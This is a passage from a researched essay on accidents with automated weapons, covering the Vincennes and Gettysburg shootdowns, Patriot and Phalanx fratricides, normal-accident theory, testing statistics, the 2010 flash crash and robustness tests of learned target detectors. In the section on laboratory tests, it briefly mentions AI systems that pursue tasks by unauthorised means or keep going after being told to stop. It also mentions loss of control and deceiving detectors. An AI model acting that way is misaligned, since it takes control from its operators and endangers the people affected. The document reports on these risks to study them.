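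The F-14 label came from a single stray signal, when an operator's console briefly registered a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The console picked up replies only from a distance that the operator set by hand. He had set it to the distance of the airport, which Iran's air force shared, and the setting did not follow the airliner as it flew away. The signal may well have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The operator announced an F-14. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody else in the ship's operations room challenged the label.

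The false report of a descent is harder to explain. In the last minute or so, another operator repeatedly reported, by some accounts shouting, that the aircraft was losing height, though his display would have shown it climbing. The captain's adviser on air threats passed the report on without checking his own display, which would also have shown a climb. The large screens the captain was watching could not show altitude in real time. Medical specialists who examined the case proposed "scenario fulfilment" as an explanation, in which a person who is sure of what is happening fails to take in data that don't fit.

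The captain decided to fire only seven minutes after the crew first detected the airliner, and for most of that time he was directing a gun battle with Iranian boats. One of his guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so sharply at 30 knots that books fell off the desks. The airliner did not respond to repeated warnings, but investigators noted that such warnings did not clearly identify which aircraft the ship was addressing. The captain had less than a minute to make his final decision, and he turned the firing key himself.

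Two senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it. He argued that even without the F-14 label, the crew would have treated the aircraft as "unidentified assumed hostile", because it had taken off from an airfield with military traffic, was flying towards the ship and was not answering. Both officers defended the captain's decision, and Crowe placed the main responsibility on Iran. They were judging a fellow American officer, and their verdicts on blame are much weaker evidence than the altitude data.

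Both sides of the debate about autonomy cite the case. Supporters of automation conclude that the computer had the right data and frightened people misread them, a view summed up in the headline of Time's report on the leaked findings, *Blaming Men, Not Machines*. This is true of the altitude, but Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify a type of aircraft, and he left that judgement to people. A computer that fired on the basis of course, speed and failure to answer might also have attacked the airliner. The published investigation omits the ship's combat settings, so nobody outside the Navy can work out what Aegis would have done in automatic mode.

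Opponents of autonomy see the case as proof that a human decision-maker is a weak safeguard when a fast and complicated system supplies all the information. The case also supports their view, though Crowe recommended a simple remedy for part of the problem, a display showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

### Failed identification aboard USS Gettysburg

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, local time, another American cruiser with Aegis, USS Gettysburg, fired missiles at two US Navy F/A-18s over the Red Sea. It destroyed one, whose two crew members ejected safely, and narrowly missed the other. The Navy published its investigation a year later. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), people aboard the Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the system listed the two jets as "unknown" instead of "friendly". The ship's crew mistook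 the first jet for an anti-ship missile of the kind Yemen's Houthi forces had been firing.

Two aids to identification had been breaking down intermittently: the ship's IFF and Link 16, the radio network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the people on watch did not know the IFF was faulty. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and a radar aircraft overhead had radar trouble. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group it was defending.

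Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. The ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

The investigators attributed the decision to fire to the captain and called it "neither responsible nor prudent", so Aegis apparently did not fire by itself. The Navy relieved him of command. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the incident to a lack of joint training, too little questioning of decisions aboard the cruiser and poor cohesion in the group. It doesn't mention the faulty equipment, but according to TWZ, senior officers told reporters that the IFF software problem affected ships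 throughout the fleet and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults since the incident.

An official finding of human error therefore does not mean that the machine worked properly. The tapes from the Vincennes support the conclusion that its system did, but the Gettysburg's captain made a bad decision using poor information, much of which came from equipment that his crew wrongly thought was working.

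### Guns that fired by themselves

The accidents with Phalanx, the automatic ship's gun, are closer to the popular picture of a weapon that goes wrong on its own, but the public accounts of them are much less detailed. In October 1989, during an exercise, the USS El Paso's gun hit a target drone and then fired at it again as it fell. Some of the bullets struck the bridge of the USS Iwo Jima, killing an officer and wounding a sailor.

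In February 1991, off Kuwait, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that confuses radar, to defend against an approaching Iraqi missile. The gun on a nearby frigate, the USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode. It locked on to the chaff and hit the Missouri, but killed no one. In June 1996, the gun of a Japanese destroyer, the Yūgiri, shot down an American aircraft towing a practice target. Both crew members survived. Investigators blamed an officer for giving the order to fire too early, while the aircraft was still within range.

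These guns fired at moving objects, as their designers intended, and none seems to have broken down. They caused harm because of what was nearby.

On 12 October 2007, during an exercise at Lohatla in South Africa, an anti-aircraft gun swung uncontrollably while firing, killing nine soldiers and wounding 14. The defence minister, presenting the results of the official inquiry in 2008, blamed a small pin that had broken inside the gun. A gun with no software could fail in the same way. Early press reports had suggested a computer fault, and people still cite the accident as a case of a robot out of control, but public accounts don't establish that the gun was selecting targets at the time.

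### Sorting the accidents by cause

Most of these accidents had several causes. The table gives the main ones and adds the Ukrainian airliner that an Iranian missile unit shot down near Tehran in January 2020. Iran's investigators said the crew had moved the unit without realigning its radar, so the airliner seemed to approach from the wrong direction, and that the operator fired without approval.

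| Main cause | Accident | What led directly to the shot | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical fault | Lohatla, 2007 | A broken part | 9 |
| Misclassification by the machine | USS Jarrett, 1991 | Automatic fire | 0 |
| Misclassification and crew deference | Tornado, 2003 | The crew's decision | 2 |
| Misclassification and wrong mode | F/A-18 in Iraq, 2003 | Automatic fire | 1 |
| Friendly ship in the line of fire | USS El Paso, 1989 | Automatic fire | 1 |
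| Order given too early | Yūgiri, 1996 | An officer's order | 0 |
| Misreading of correct data | Iran Air 655, 1988 | The captain's decision | 290 |
| Radar set up wrongly | Ukrainian airliner, 2020 | The operator's decision | 176 |
| Failed identification equipment and poor awareness | USS Gettysburg, 2024 | The captain's decision | 0 |

A person decided to fire in the accidents that caused 468 of the 479 deaths, so the list is mostly about people working with automatic systems and contains little evidence about fully automatic fire. The figures do not show that human decisions are more dangerous than automatic fire, because two airliners account for nearly all the deaths, and crews may approve shots far more often than they leave a system to fire alone.

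The list also helps explain why a person's approval can add so little safety. Suppose a machine mislabels one friendly aircraft in 10,000, and an operator with other sources of information catches nine out of ten of these errors. Together they will fire on one friendly aircraft in 100,000. If the operator has only the machine's label, the rate stays at one in 10,000. The Tornado's IFF should have given the Patriot crew an independent check, but it failed without anyone knowing.

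Scharre accepts that people err, but argues that someone who has to authorise each attack can stop a faulty weapon before it does more damage. The Gettysburg incident gives this argument mixed support. The ship fired at the second jet about a minute after firing at the first, but never fired at the third.

### Bode and Watts on human control

*Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), by Ingvild Bode of the University of Southern Denmark and Tom Watts, then at the University of Hertfordshire, examined 28 air defence systems and several well-known failures, including those involving the two airliners. Bode and Watts thought that such cases revealed a general trend. Announcing the results, Bode (2021) wrote that decades of developing, testing and using these systems had "incrementally diminished" meaningful human control in particular uses of force. The systems therefore set a bad precedent for what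 states accept as control.

They argue that a person may keep the formal power to approve or stop an attack while losing what is needed to use it well. They say operators must understand how the system chooses targets and where it is weak, know enough about the situation around them, and be able to question the machine's recommendation in the time available. The Patriot crew in Kuwait fell short on all three. They did not know how broad the missile criteria were, could not see the wider air picture, and had a minute to decide after training that discouraged doubt.

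The study's co-publisher, the campaign group Drone Wars UK (2021), acknowledges as a limit that air defences with an operator in control are "not completely autonomous". The study also chose well-known failures, so it can show how control breaks down but not how often. A study of ordinary watches might find many crews who questioned a label and held their fire, cases that would not have led to an inquiry.

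UNIDIR doubted that human-machine teams, a common proposal for managing the risk, would be enough to prevent accidents. It drew on aerospace research showing that more autonomy can make the operator's job harder. An operator who has been out of the loop often has only seconds to work out what the system is doing before stepping in.

### The reply that accidents are few

Defenders of automatic air defences reply that dozens of countries have used them for decades with few known serious accidents. The systems also save lives. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* credits Patriot with destroying all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles it engaged in 2003. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success.

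People make such mistakes without automatic weapons too. During the same campaign in Iraq, an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that its pilot believed to be an enemy missile site. Not firing can be just as deadly. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark, whose Phalanx was on standby and never fired. Two missiles hit the ship, killing 37 sailors. A count of the people killed by automatic fire should be accompanied by a count of those who died because a weapon was not in automatic mode.

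This is a good argument against switching these systems off, but a weaker answer to Bode and Watts, who can accept that accidents are rare. Their claim is about whether the operator could have recognised and stopped a mistake, and a crew may lack that ability for years before a mistake happens. Success against missiles also doesn't show that a system is safe when many friendly aircraft are flying. The Patriot batteries of 2003 were very good at stopping missiles but had serious trouble operating safely around friendly aircraft.

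### The missing denominator

The accident rate depends on what the accidents are divided by. In 2003, two of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units hit friendly aircraft, a rate of 18 per cent, which Hawley reports the Army found unacceptable. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so the rate per sortie was about one in 20,000. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so the rate per observation was perhaps one in a million or lower.

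A pilot wants to know the risk per flight, but a commander deciding whether to trust a launch recommendation needs something closer to the 18 per cent. That figure is very uncertain. By a standard statistical method, two errors in 11 engagements are compatible with a long-run error rate of anything from about 2 to 52 per cent.

An accident rate for automatic mode cannot be calculated from these figures, because it would require operating logs, which armed forces seldom publish. Combining decades of service would not give a reliable rate either, because the systems kept changing. For example, after 2003 the Army wrote new Patriot software to correct many of the faults that the war had exposed, so the system's earlier record may not reflect its later performance.

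The count of accidents is also incomplete. The full Defense Science Board report and the Army's inquiries into the Patriot shootings are classified, and the Navy removed many of the conclusions from the Gettysburg investigation. A mistaken shot that misses is also much easier to conceal than one that destroys an airliner or an ally's aircraft.

Near misses usually come to light by chance. In June 1988, a month before the Vincennes fired, another American warship challenged an aircraft landing at Dubai. A British Airways crew thought the warning was meant for them, turned as directed and nearly collided with another airliner. The event is on record because Dubai's air traffic controllers protested. The public learned that the Gettysburg had targeted a third jet only because the Navy was investigating the loss of the first.

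## Why complex weapons can fail in unforeseen ways

Armed forces publish too little data for anyone to calculate an accident rate, so much of the safety argument against autonomous weapons relies on theories of how complicated machines fail. Those theories come mainly from studies of nuclear plants, aircraft and spacecraft. Scharre's 2016 report on operational risk applies them to weapons.

### Forecasting and correction

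In Scharre's account, effective control of an autonomous machine requires that the operator can predict how it will behave in its surroundings, including the conditions in which it will fail, and can correct it when it does something unintended. He considers control lost when the machine is no longer doing what its operator intended. For a weapon, that usually means attacking the wrong target, which can happen even when the weapon is carrying out its instructions.

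Prediction and the ability to intervene can each partly make up for weakness in the other. A sailor can switch off a ship's gun, so if its behavior was poorly predicted, it may fire wrongly for only a few seconds. The crew of an original Harpy can't recall it, so their control consists entirely of what they foresaw before launch.

Scharre uses "damage potential" to mean the harm a faulty machine could do before anyone corrects it. It grows with how dangerous the task is and how long correction takes after a failure. It also depends on a weapon's speed of attack, ammunition and range, so a bomber carrying 40,000 pounds of bombs has far more damage potential than a small drone with a pistol, even if both are fully autonomous.

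Suppose a drone with six missiles hunts for enemy radars. A software flaw makes it mistake civilian weather radars for military ones, and it finds a weather radar every two minutes. An operator supervising the drone needs five minutes to notice the problem and stop it. The numbers are invented, but the comparison follows Scharre's reasoning.

| Operation | What ends the failure | Wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|
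| Semi-autonomous | The operator rejects the first target, or sees the result of the first strike and rejects the next | 0 or 1 |
| Supervised | The operator stops the drone after five minutes | 3 |
| Fully autonomous | The drone runs out of missiles | 6 |

Supervision helps less as the weapon gets faster. If the drone attacked every ten seconds, it would fire all six missiles within a minute, before the operator could press the stop button.

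A supervised drone also needs a radio link, and its designers have to decide what it does when the link fails. Scharre describes three options. A "fail-safe" drone attacks only targets that a person has already authorised. A "fail-dangerous" one may also use limited force to defend itself. A "fail-deadly" one goes on attacking new targets, so jamming turns it into a fully autonomous weapon. Crews of today's supervised defences can usually walk over and disable them by hand, but the operator of a distant drone has to rely on software to stop it, and that software may have failed too.

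A weapon that can do more damage when it fails can still be less risky if it fails less often. Scharre concedes that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control. Suppose the semi-autonomous drone makes one wrong attack in every 100 missions, while the fully autonomous one fails in one mission in 1,000 but makes six wrong attacks when it does. Over 1,000 missions, the semi-autonomous drone would make ten wrong attacks and the autonomous one six. The autonomous drone would do less harm on average, but its worst mission would be much worse. A commander would need to know both failure rates to choose between them, and one worried about starting a war by accident might reasonably care more about the worst mission than the average.

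### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in systems with two properties. One is complex interaction, in which parts that seem unrelated affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators can't see. The other is tight coupling, in which the parts have so little slack between them that one failure causes the next before anyone can step in. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they arise from the way the system is built, even though they may be very rare.

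His main example, which Scharre retells, was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, so their water could not get through. A repair tag hid the light that would have revealed this. The reactor shut itself down, but its core was still hot. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, and its indicator failed too. All this took 13 seconds. The operators, in a control room with some 2,000 alarms, took eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that the relief valve was stuck open. Nobody died, but the clean-up cost about $1 billion.

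Each fault was ordinary, and an engineer could have prevented any of them, but the combination was hard to foresee. Adding safety devices may not help, because every device is another part that can interact with the rest. UNIDIR lists redundancy, the use of backups, as a cause of accidents in its own right. Backups can hide what a system is doing and encourage people to take more risks.

UNIDIR expects at least some autonomous weapons to be complex and tightly coupled, or to work inside larger systems that are. The theory fits a group of drones that share data and divide targets among themselves, because the group is both complex and tightly coupled. It fits a ship's gun much less well, because the gun is tightly coupled, with only seconds to act, but fairly simple. Requiring a person to approve each attack loosens the coupling. C-RAM, an American system that protects land bases from rockets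 and mortar shells, automatically marks out no-fire zones around friendly aircraft but waits for an operator to confirm each target. Scharre compares that operator to a circuit breaker, because the operator keeps a mistake in one engagement from carrying straight over into the next.

Scharre also treats the Patriot shootings of 2003 as normal accidents. The description fits the loss of the American F/A-18, in which a false missile track, an automatic firing mode and an order to make the launchers ready combined in a way the crew had not expected. It fits the loss of the British Tornado less well. Tests and exercises had already shown that Patriot had trouble classifying and identifying aircraft, so that loss is better evidence of neglect than of unforeseeable complexity.

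Weapons in war face an opponent who wants them to fail, which power plants normally don't. Scharre lists hacking, false signals and what he calls behavioural hacking, in which an enemy learns how a weapon reacts and exploits those reactions. Commanders want to be able to predict what a weapon will do, but UNIDIR points out that a weapon that behaves too predictably is easier for the enemy to counter.

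### The navy as a counterexample

Some dangerous organisations have far fewer accidents than Perrow's theory would suggest. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes one example, the flight decks of American aircraft carriers. Crews there launch and land jets on a short, moving runway among fuel and live bombs. Many of the crew are young and inexperienced, and almost all leave within about 40 months.

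The researchers attributed the good record to working practices. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck has a duty to halt flight operations on seeing a danger, and is not punished for a false alarm and often publicly praised for a correct one. During a landing, up to a dozen people around the ship listen to the same radio traffic and react to anything out of place. Crews also train continuously, and when the navy cut one carrier's preparation by two weeks to save money, the researchers saw the risks rise.

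Rochlin and colleagues' best figures concern the cables that catch a landing aircraft. Separate teams set the cables' four engines by hand for each aircraft's weight and speed. By April 1987, aircraft had made 250,000 such landings on the USS Enterprise, which took about a million settings, and the ship had no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong setting. Rochlin and colleagues estimated the rate of serious uncorrected errors at about one in a million, based on the memories of experienced sailors across the fleet.

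Scharre cites another success, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which covers design, materials, construction and testing. Between 1915 and 1963, the navy lost 16 submarines outside combat. The programme began in 1963. By 2003, when an admiral described it to Congress, the navy had lost one more, which the programme had not certified.

These records are evidence against a fatalistic reading of Perrow, because they show that organisations can greatly reduce accidents, even with hazardous machines and inexperienced crews. But the researchers chose their cases for their success, and a later book, *Organizing for Reliability*, cautions that the units in the original studies may not have represented the organisations around them. In 2024 the cruiser Gettysburg, which belonged to the same navy and was defending a carrier, shot down an American jet.

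The carrier's methods are even harder to apply to autonomous weapons, since most of these methods depend on people who watch the work and can stop it. A navy can use them when it designs, maintains and launches a fully autonomous weapon, but no sailor can stop the weapon once it is out of contact. Rochlin and colleagues also observed that the balance shifts from safety towards effectiveness in wartime. Scharre doubts that many different armed forces could all meet the submariners' standard, and notes that Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents.

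Neither school gives a failure rate for autonomous weapons. Perrow's theory establishes that a complex weapon can fail in ways that even careful designers did not foresee, but not how often this will happen or whether it will happen more often than human error. The theory is also hard to disprove, since a supporter can always say that a system without accidents hasn't run for long enough.

Human operators do not always handle complexity better than automation does. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. Scharre notes that the aircraft was flying normally and there was no emergency, but the pilots misunderstood what it was doing and stalled it, killing all 228 people aboard. The automation contributed by making the aircraft hard to understand, but it would have been safer if the pilots had left the controls alone.

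### What a clean test record can show

If theory can't supply the failure rate, people who know the machine can still give very different estimates. Scharre recalls that when the physicist Richard Feynman investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, he found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly one in 100 flights, while managers put it as low as one in 100,000. Two shuttles were lost in 135 missions, so the engineers were much closer.

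Testing is a better guide, but detecting rare failures takes a great many tests. As a rule of thumb, dividing three by the number of trials without a failure gives the highest failure rate still compatible with that record, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If a weapon fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians set this equal to 0.05 and solve for p. When p is small, the solution is very close to 3/n.

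After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is therefore 3/300, or 1 per cent. A weapon that failed 1 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 300. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 trials without a failure. Even that rate may be too high for a weapon that meets friendly or civilian objects very often, since a million such encounters would produce about 100 failures. By the same rule, a million cable settings without a loss put the upper bound for the Enterprise at three in a million, consistent with the researchers' estimate, but few weapons will ever undergo a million realistic trials.

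The bound is an upper limit, so the true failure rate may be far lower, and engineers may have other good reasons to think it is. But 300 firings on one desert range in clear weather are little evidence of how the weapon will perform in fog or against an enemy who has studied it.

Software makes this worse because it changes. Wallach objects that every fix or new feature calls for another round of testing. The 300 trials tested the old version, so after an update the count may have to start again from zero. If a system learns continually, testers may never get more than a few trials of any one version. Wallach adds that learning can change the algorithm that processes the information as well as the information itself, so testers can't assume that the familiar parts still work as before.

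Larger programs also tend to contain more errors. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing can cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines. Even at the lower rates, that would leave 2,000 to 10,000 errors, though most might never matter. Testers also cannot try every combination of conditions. A system with only 40 relevant conditions, each either present or absent, has about 1.1 trillion combinations, and checking them all at 1,000 a second would take roughly 35 years.

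Engineers can partly address this unpredictability by freezing the software before a mission, rerunning thousands of simulated cases after each update, and showing that a change to the navigation code doesn't affect target recognition. These measures weaken Wallach's argument against weapons whose software stays fixed between updates, but his argument remains very strong against weapons that learn in the field. Simulations also include only the conditions their makers thought of. UNIDIR noted in 2016 that nobody could formally prove how a machine learning system would behave, although engineers can do so for some conventional software.

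### One fault in every copy

A common-mode failure is a single fault that makes every copy of a system fail in the same way, so a backup computer running the same code doesn't protect against a fault in that code. The US Air Force had such a failure when it first deployed F-22 fighters to the Pacific. According to Scharre, the computers on all eight aircraft shut down as they crossed the international date line. He cites the incident as an unforeseen interaction between software and its surroundings. The line's location was well known, but no test had revealed how crossing it would affect the software.

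Suppose an army activates 100 identical weapons, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing on a mission. The expected number of failures is one (100 × 0.01) whether the faults are independent or shared, but the distribution of failures is very different in the two cases.

| | Independent faults | One fully shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that no weapon fails | 37% | 99% |
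| Chance that five or more fail | 0.3% | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | 1 in 10^200 | 1% |

A short service record would make weapons that share a fault look safer than weapons with independent faults, even though the shared fault is more dangerous. When faults are independent, the army will probably see a failure or two and have a chance to investigate. But weapons that share a fault all work perfectly in 99 missions out of 100 and all fail together in the remaining one.

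The shared fault also undermines the test calculation, because testing 100 copies of the same program in the same conditions counts as only one trial for that fault. Real weapons will usually fall between fully independent and fully shared failures, because copies share their software but do not all meet the condition that triggers the fault. Weapons released together over the same area are closer to the shared case.

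Scharre contrasts identical software with people, who are unlikely to make exactly the same mistake by the thousand. Human variety does give some protection, but he may overstate it. Soldiers share training, orders and equipment, and the Patriot crews of 2003 had all learned to trust the same screen. Identical software also has an advantage, because engineers can correct a fault in every copy once they find it. Until then, the safest course may be to limit how many copies are active at once.

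### When both sides are automatic

A weapon may work as its makers intended and still cause a disaster when it interacts with enemy weapons. Suppose one side's drones jam any radar that tracks them, and the other side's missile batteries fire on anything that jams them. The drones, in turn, fire on any battery that launches a missile. Each rule looks defensive to the people who wrote it. If every step takes half a second, the two sides will be exchanging missiles within two seconds of the first radar contact. Neither side could have tested how the two systems would interact, because neither had the other's software.

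Scharre calls the possible result a "flash war", after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 in the American stock market. The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the two American market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC. Prices were already falling on bad economic news from Europe. Chilton, a CFTC commissioner at the time, recounted in *Crash Cart* (2010) that an investment firm then started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to a share index, worth over $4 billion.

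The selling program set its pace by the volume of trading in the previous minute, without regard to price or time, according to passages from the findings quoted by Mother Jones (2010). High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another. This raised trading volume, so the selling program sold faster. *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a blog summary, reports that 27,000 contracts changed hands in 14 seconds for a net change of only about 200. The contract lost more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes, and the fall spread to shares. By 2:47 p.m., the Dow Jones index was down about 9 per cent on the day, according to preliminary figures from SEC and CFTC (2010).

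Recent writers still use this example. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) treats the crash as a feedback loop, in which a system's output becomes its next input, and argues that speed makes it especially dangerous. Competition pushes traders to use programs that act much faster than the people overseeing them. Armed forces may face the same pressure, since a side that waits for human approval could lose to one that doesn't.

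The crash is good evidence that automatic systems can interact in ways none of their owners intended, but weaker evidence about how a war would begin. Its cause is also disputed. Chilton found "no one culprit", and in 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader with market manipulation that officials said had contributed to the crash. Several programs interacted badly, but someone may also have been deliberately manipulating them.

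Markets also have an outside authority that can halt trading for everyone. The rebound began when the futures exchange's software automatically paused trading, and share prices recovered most of their losses within half an hour. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats the crash as a precedent for gradual loss of control but acknowledges that it cost no lives. As Scharre observes, nobody can call "time out" in a war. Each side can build safeguards into its own weapons, such as requiring human approval after the first shot, but it risks facing an enemy that has not done the same.

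In other respects, war is less prone to runaway loops than a market. Trading programs can exchange nearly 2,000 contracts a second at almost no cost, but missiles take time to arrive and launchers run out of them. A clash between two groups of drones might be over in a minute, and commanders on both sides would then have to decide whether to send more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns of violence escalating before people can intervene, but it presents automated missile retaliation as something "we can imagine" rather than something that has happened.

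A single mistaken nuclear response could be catastrophic, so limited ammunition is no safeguard. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) cites the flash crash in discussing automated nuclear systems, because such systems may act too fast for anyone to correct an error. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles approaching. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought that a real attack would involve far more missiles and reported a malfunction. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches. An automatic launch system using the same satellite data would have treated the attack as real, unless someone had programmed it to discount so small a number.

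## Laboratory tests of learning systems

Sunlight on clouds caused the Soviet satellites' false alarm in 1983 because their designers had not prepared them for it. Software that learns to recognise targets from examples can fail for the same reason. Researchers can study such failures in a laboratory by changing the scene and measuring how much worse the software performs. They also study AI systems that pursue a task by means nobody authorised, or carry on after someone tells them to stop. Writers on autonomous weapons call both problems a loss of control, but evidence that a weapon will misidentify targets, for example by mistaking a tractor for a tank, is not evidence that it will disobey its operators.

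### How a network learns a target

Engineers build a learned recogniser from labelled images rather than a written description of what a tank looks like. They collect the images, and people draw a box round each vehicle and label it. A neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers, turns the pixels of each image into an estimate of what is there and where. Training software compares the estimate with the label and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error for that image. After many thousands of repetitions, most of the estimates match the labels.

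In use, the network scores each guess and reports a tank when the score passes a threshold the engineers chose. With a lower threshold, it finds more tanks but raises more false alarms.

Nothing in this procedure specifies that the gun barrel matters and the grass doesn't. If every tank in the training images stands on grass, grass is as good a clue as a barrel, and the network may come to rely on it. Engineers call such a clue a shortcut. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes how developers commonly split one collection of images at random and use one part for training and the other for testing. The test images then show the same fields in the same weather as the training images, so an ordinary test may not expose the shortcut.

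*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) measured how well a network could take the shortcut of identifying a vehicle from its surroundings. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image of the ground from echoes collected along the path of a moving radar. For more than 25 years, researchers had tested systems that recognise vehicles in SAR images mainly on ten military vehicles in a single grass field. The 2026 study used a newer collection with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five settings. When the researchers removed the vehicle from the images, a network still named the right type 63.3 per cent of the time. Random guessing among 40 equally common types would be right 2.5 per cent of the time.

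In another test, the network was trained on simple scenes and then shown cluttered ones. Removing the background raised its accuracy by 8 points, so the background had been causing errors. A network can therefore score well on familiar images partly because it recognises the background.

### What happens when the scene changes

Engineers call a system brittle if it works well in the conditions it was built for but fails abruptly outside them. They usually measure this with average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that combines how many objects the software finds, how many of its reports are correct and how closely its boxes fit the objects. Missed vehicles, false alarms, wrong labels and badly placed boxes can all lower the score, so a 30-point fall doesn't mean that the software misses 30 per cent more vehicles.

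The most relevant recent experiment comes from TNO, a Dutch research organisation. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 images of 15 types of uncamouflaged military vehicle. The detector scored 86.6 on 190 new images of seven of these types, also uncamouflaged. It scored 56.8 on 303 images of the same seven types under branches, netting or special sheets, and branches lowered the score most.

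Most of the vehicles were still easy to see because nearly all the pictures were close-ups taken from the ground. The detector's main difficulty was telling similar vehicles apart. The seven types included the German Leopard 2 and the Russian T-90, and a weapon that confused those two might attack its own side. An overall score can't show how often this detector confused them.

In other recent tests, performance dropped by very different amounts. *SULAND v2* (2026) compared detectors that look for land mines from drones and ground robots. All of them lost accuracy on unfamiliar scenes, but the smallest loss was only about eight points. *ARMOR* (2026) tested whether a detector of objects seen from the air could withstand deliberate deception, and the detector's score fell sharply.

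| Test | What changed | Score before | Score after | Score after training for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles (Stein and colleagues) | Camouflage | 86.6 | 56.8 | 69.9 |
| Land mines, sturdiest detector (*SULAND v2*) | Unfamiliar scenes | 88.0 | 79.9 | – |
| Objects seen from the air (*ARMOR*) | Two forms of deception | 98 | 39 and 27 | 100 and 97 |

The tests apply different standards to the boxes, so the rows should not be compared with one another.

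Unfamiliar images don't always lower a detector's score. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) trained detectors on one collection of heat-camera images of drones and tested them on others. On the hardest unfamiliar collection, the average score was 2.7 out of 100. But detectors trained on that collection scored higher on two of the easier collections than detectors trained on those easier collections did, by 74.6 to 68.5 on one and 76.4 to 62.5 on the other. Hard and varied training data seem to help, and whether the new images are harder or easier than the training images matters as much as whether they are unfamiliar.

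The study also found that a detector could suddenly lose a drone that was still in view after the heat camera automatically adjusted its contrast. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) lists other differences between collections of infrared images taken from drones, including altitude, viewpoint, sensor, weather and time of day. An operator can check the weather before launching a weapon but is unlikely to think of checking the camera's contrast settings.

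*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026), a project involving TNO and several European arms companies, tested publicly available detectors on new military footage from France and Norway. The best scored 29.3, and none passed 10 on small objects seen from the air under a stricter scoring rule. The detectors had been trained on mostly civilian pictures, and the project did not compare them with versions trained on the military footage, so the low scores don't necessarily show a drop in performance. Some points were also lost for trivial errors, such as a box that left out a tank's gun barrel. The results suggest that a weapon maker without good military images can't rely on civilian data instead, but they are weak evidence about weapons whose makers have such images.

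The task was also easier than a weapon's. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) divides radar recognition into detection, which finds possible targets in a large scene, and classification, which decides what they are. Liezenga's team put tanks, cars and vans into a single "vehicle" class, so they mostly tested detection. They noted that a person would still have to judge whether a detected vehicle was a threat.

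### Training for the change

Developers can recover much of the lost accuracy if they know what change to expect. Stein's team used image-editing software to add camouflage to their training pictures. When they edited a quarter of the pictures this way, the score on real camouflaged vehicles rose from 56.8 to 69.9, and the score on bare vehicles stayed about the same. Even drawing black bars across the pictures raised the score on camouflaged vehicles to 62.6, because the network had to learn to recognize vehicles that were partly hidden.

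The team had more trouble with multi-spectral camouflage, sheets designed to hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor. They raised the score on this camouflage to 79.8 by tuning the editing software on a few real examples and using more edited images. But the new version scored 64.9 on camouflaged vehicles overall, five points below the best version. This result fits Wallach's complaint that a fix in one place can change behaviour elsewhere, although the team caught the side effect just by rerunning all the tests.

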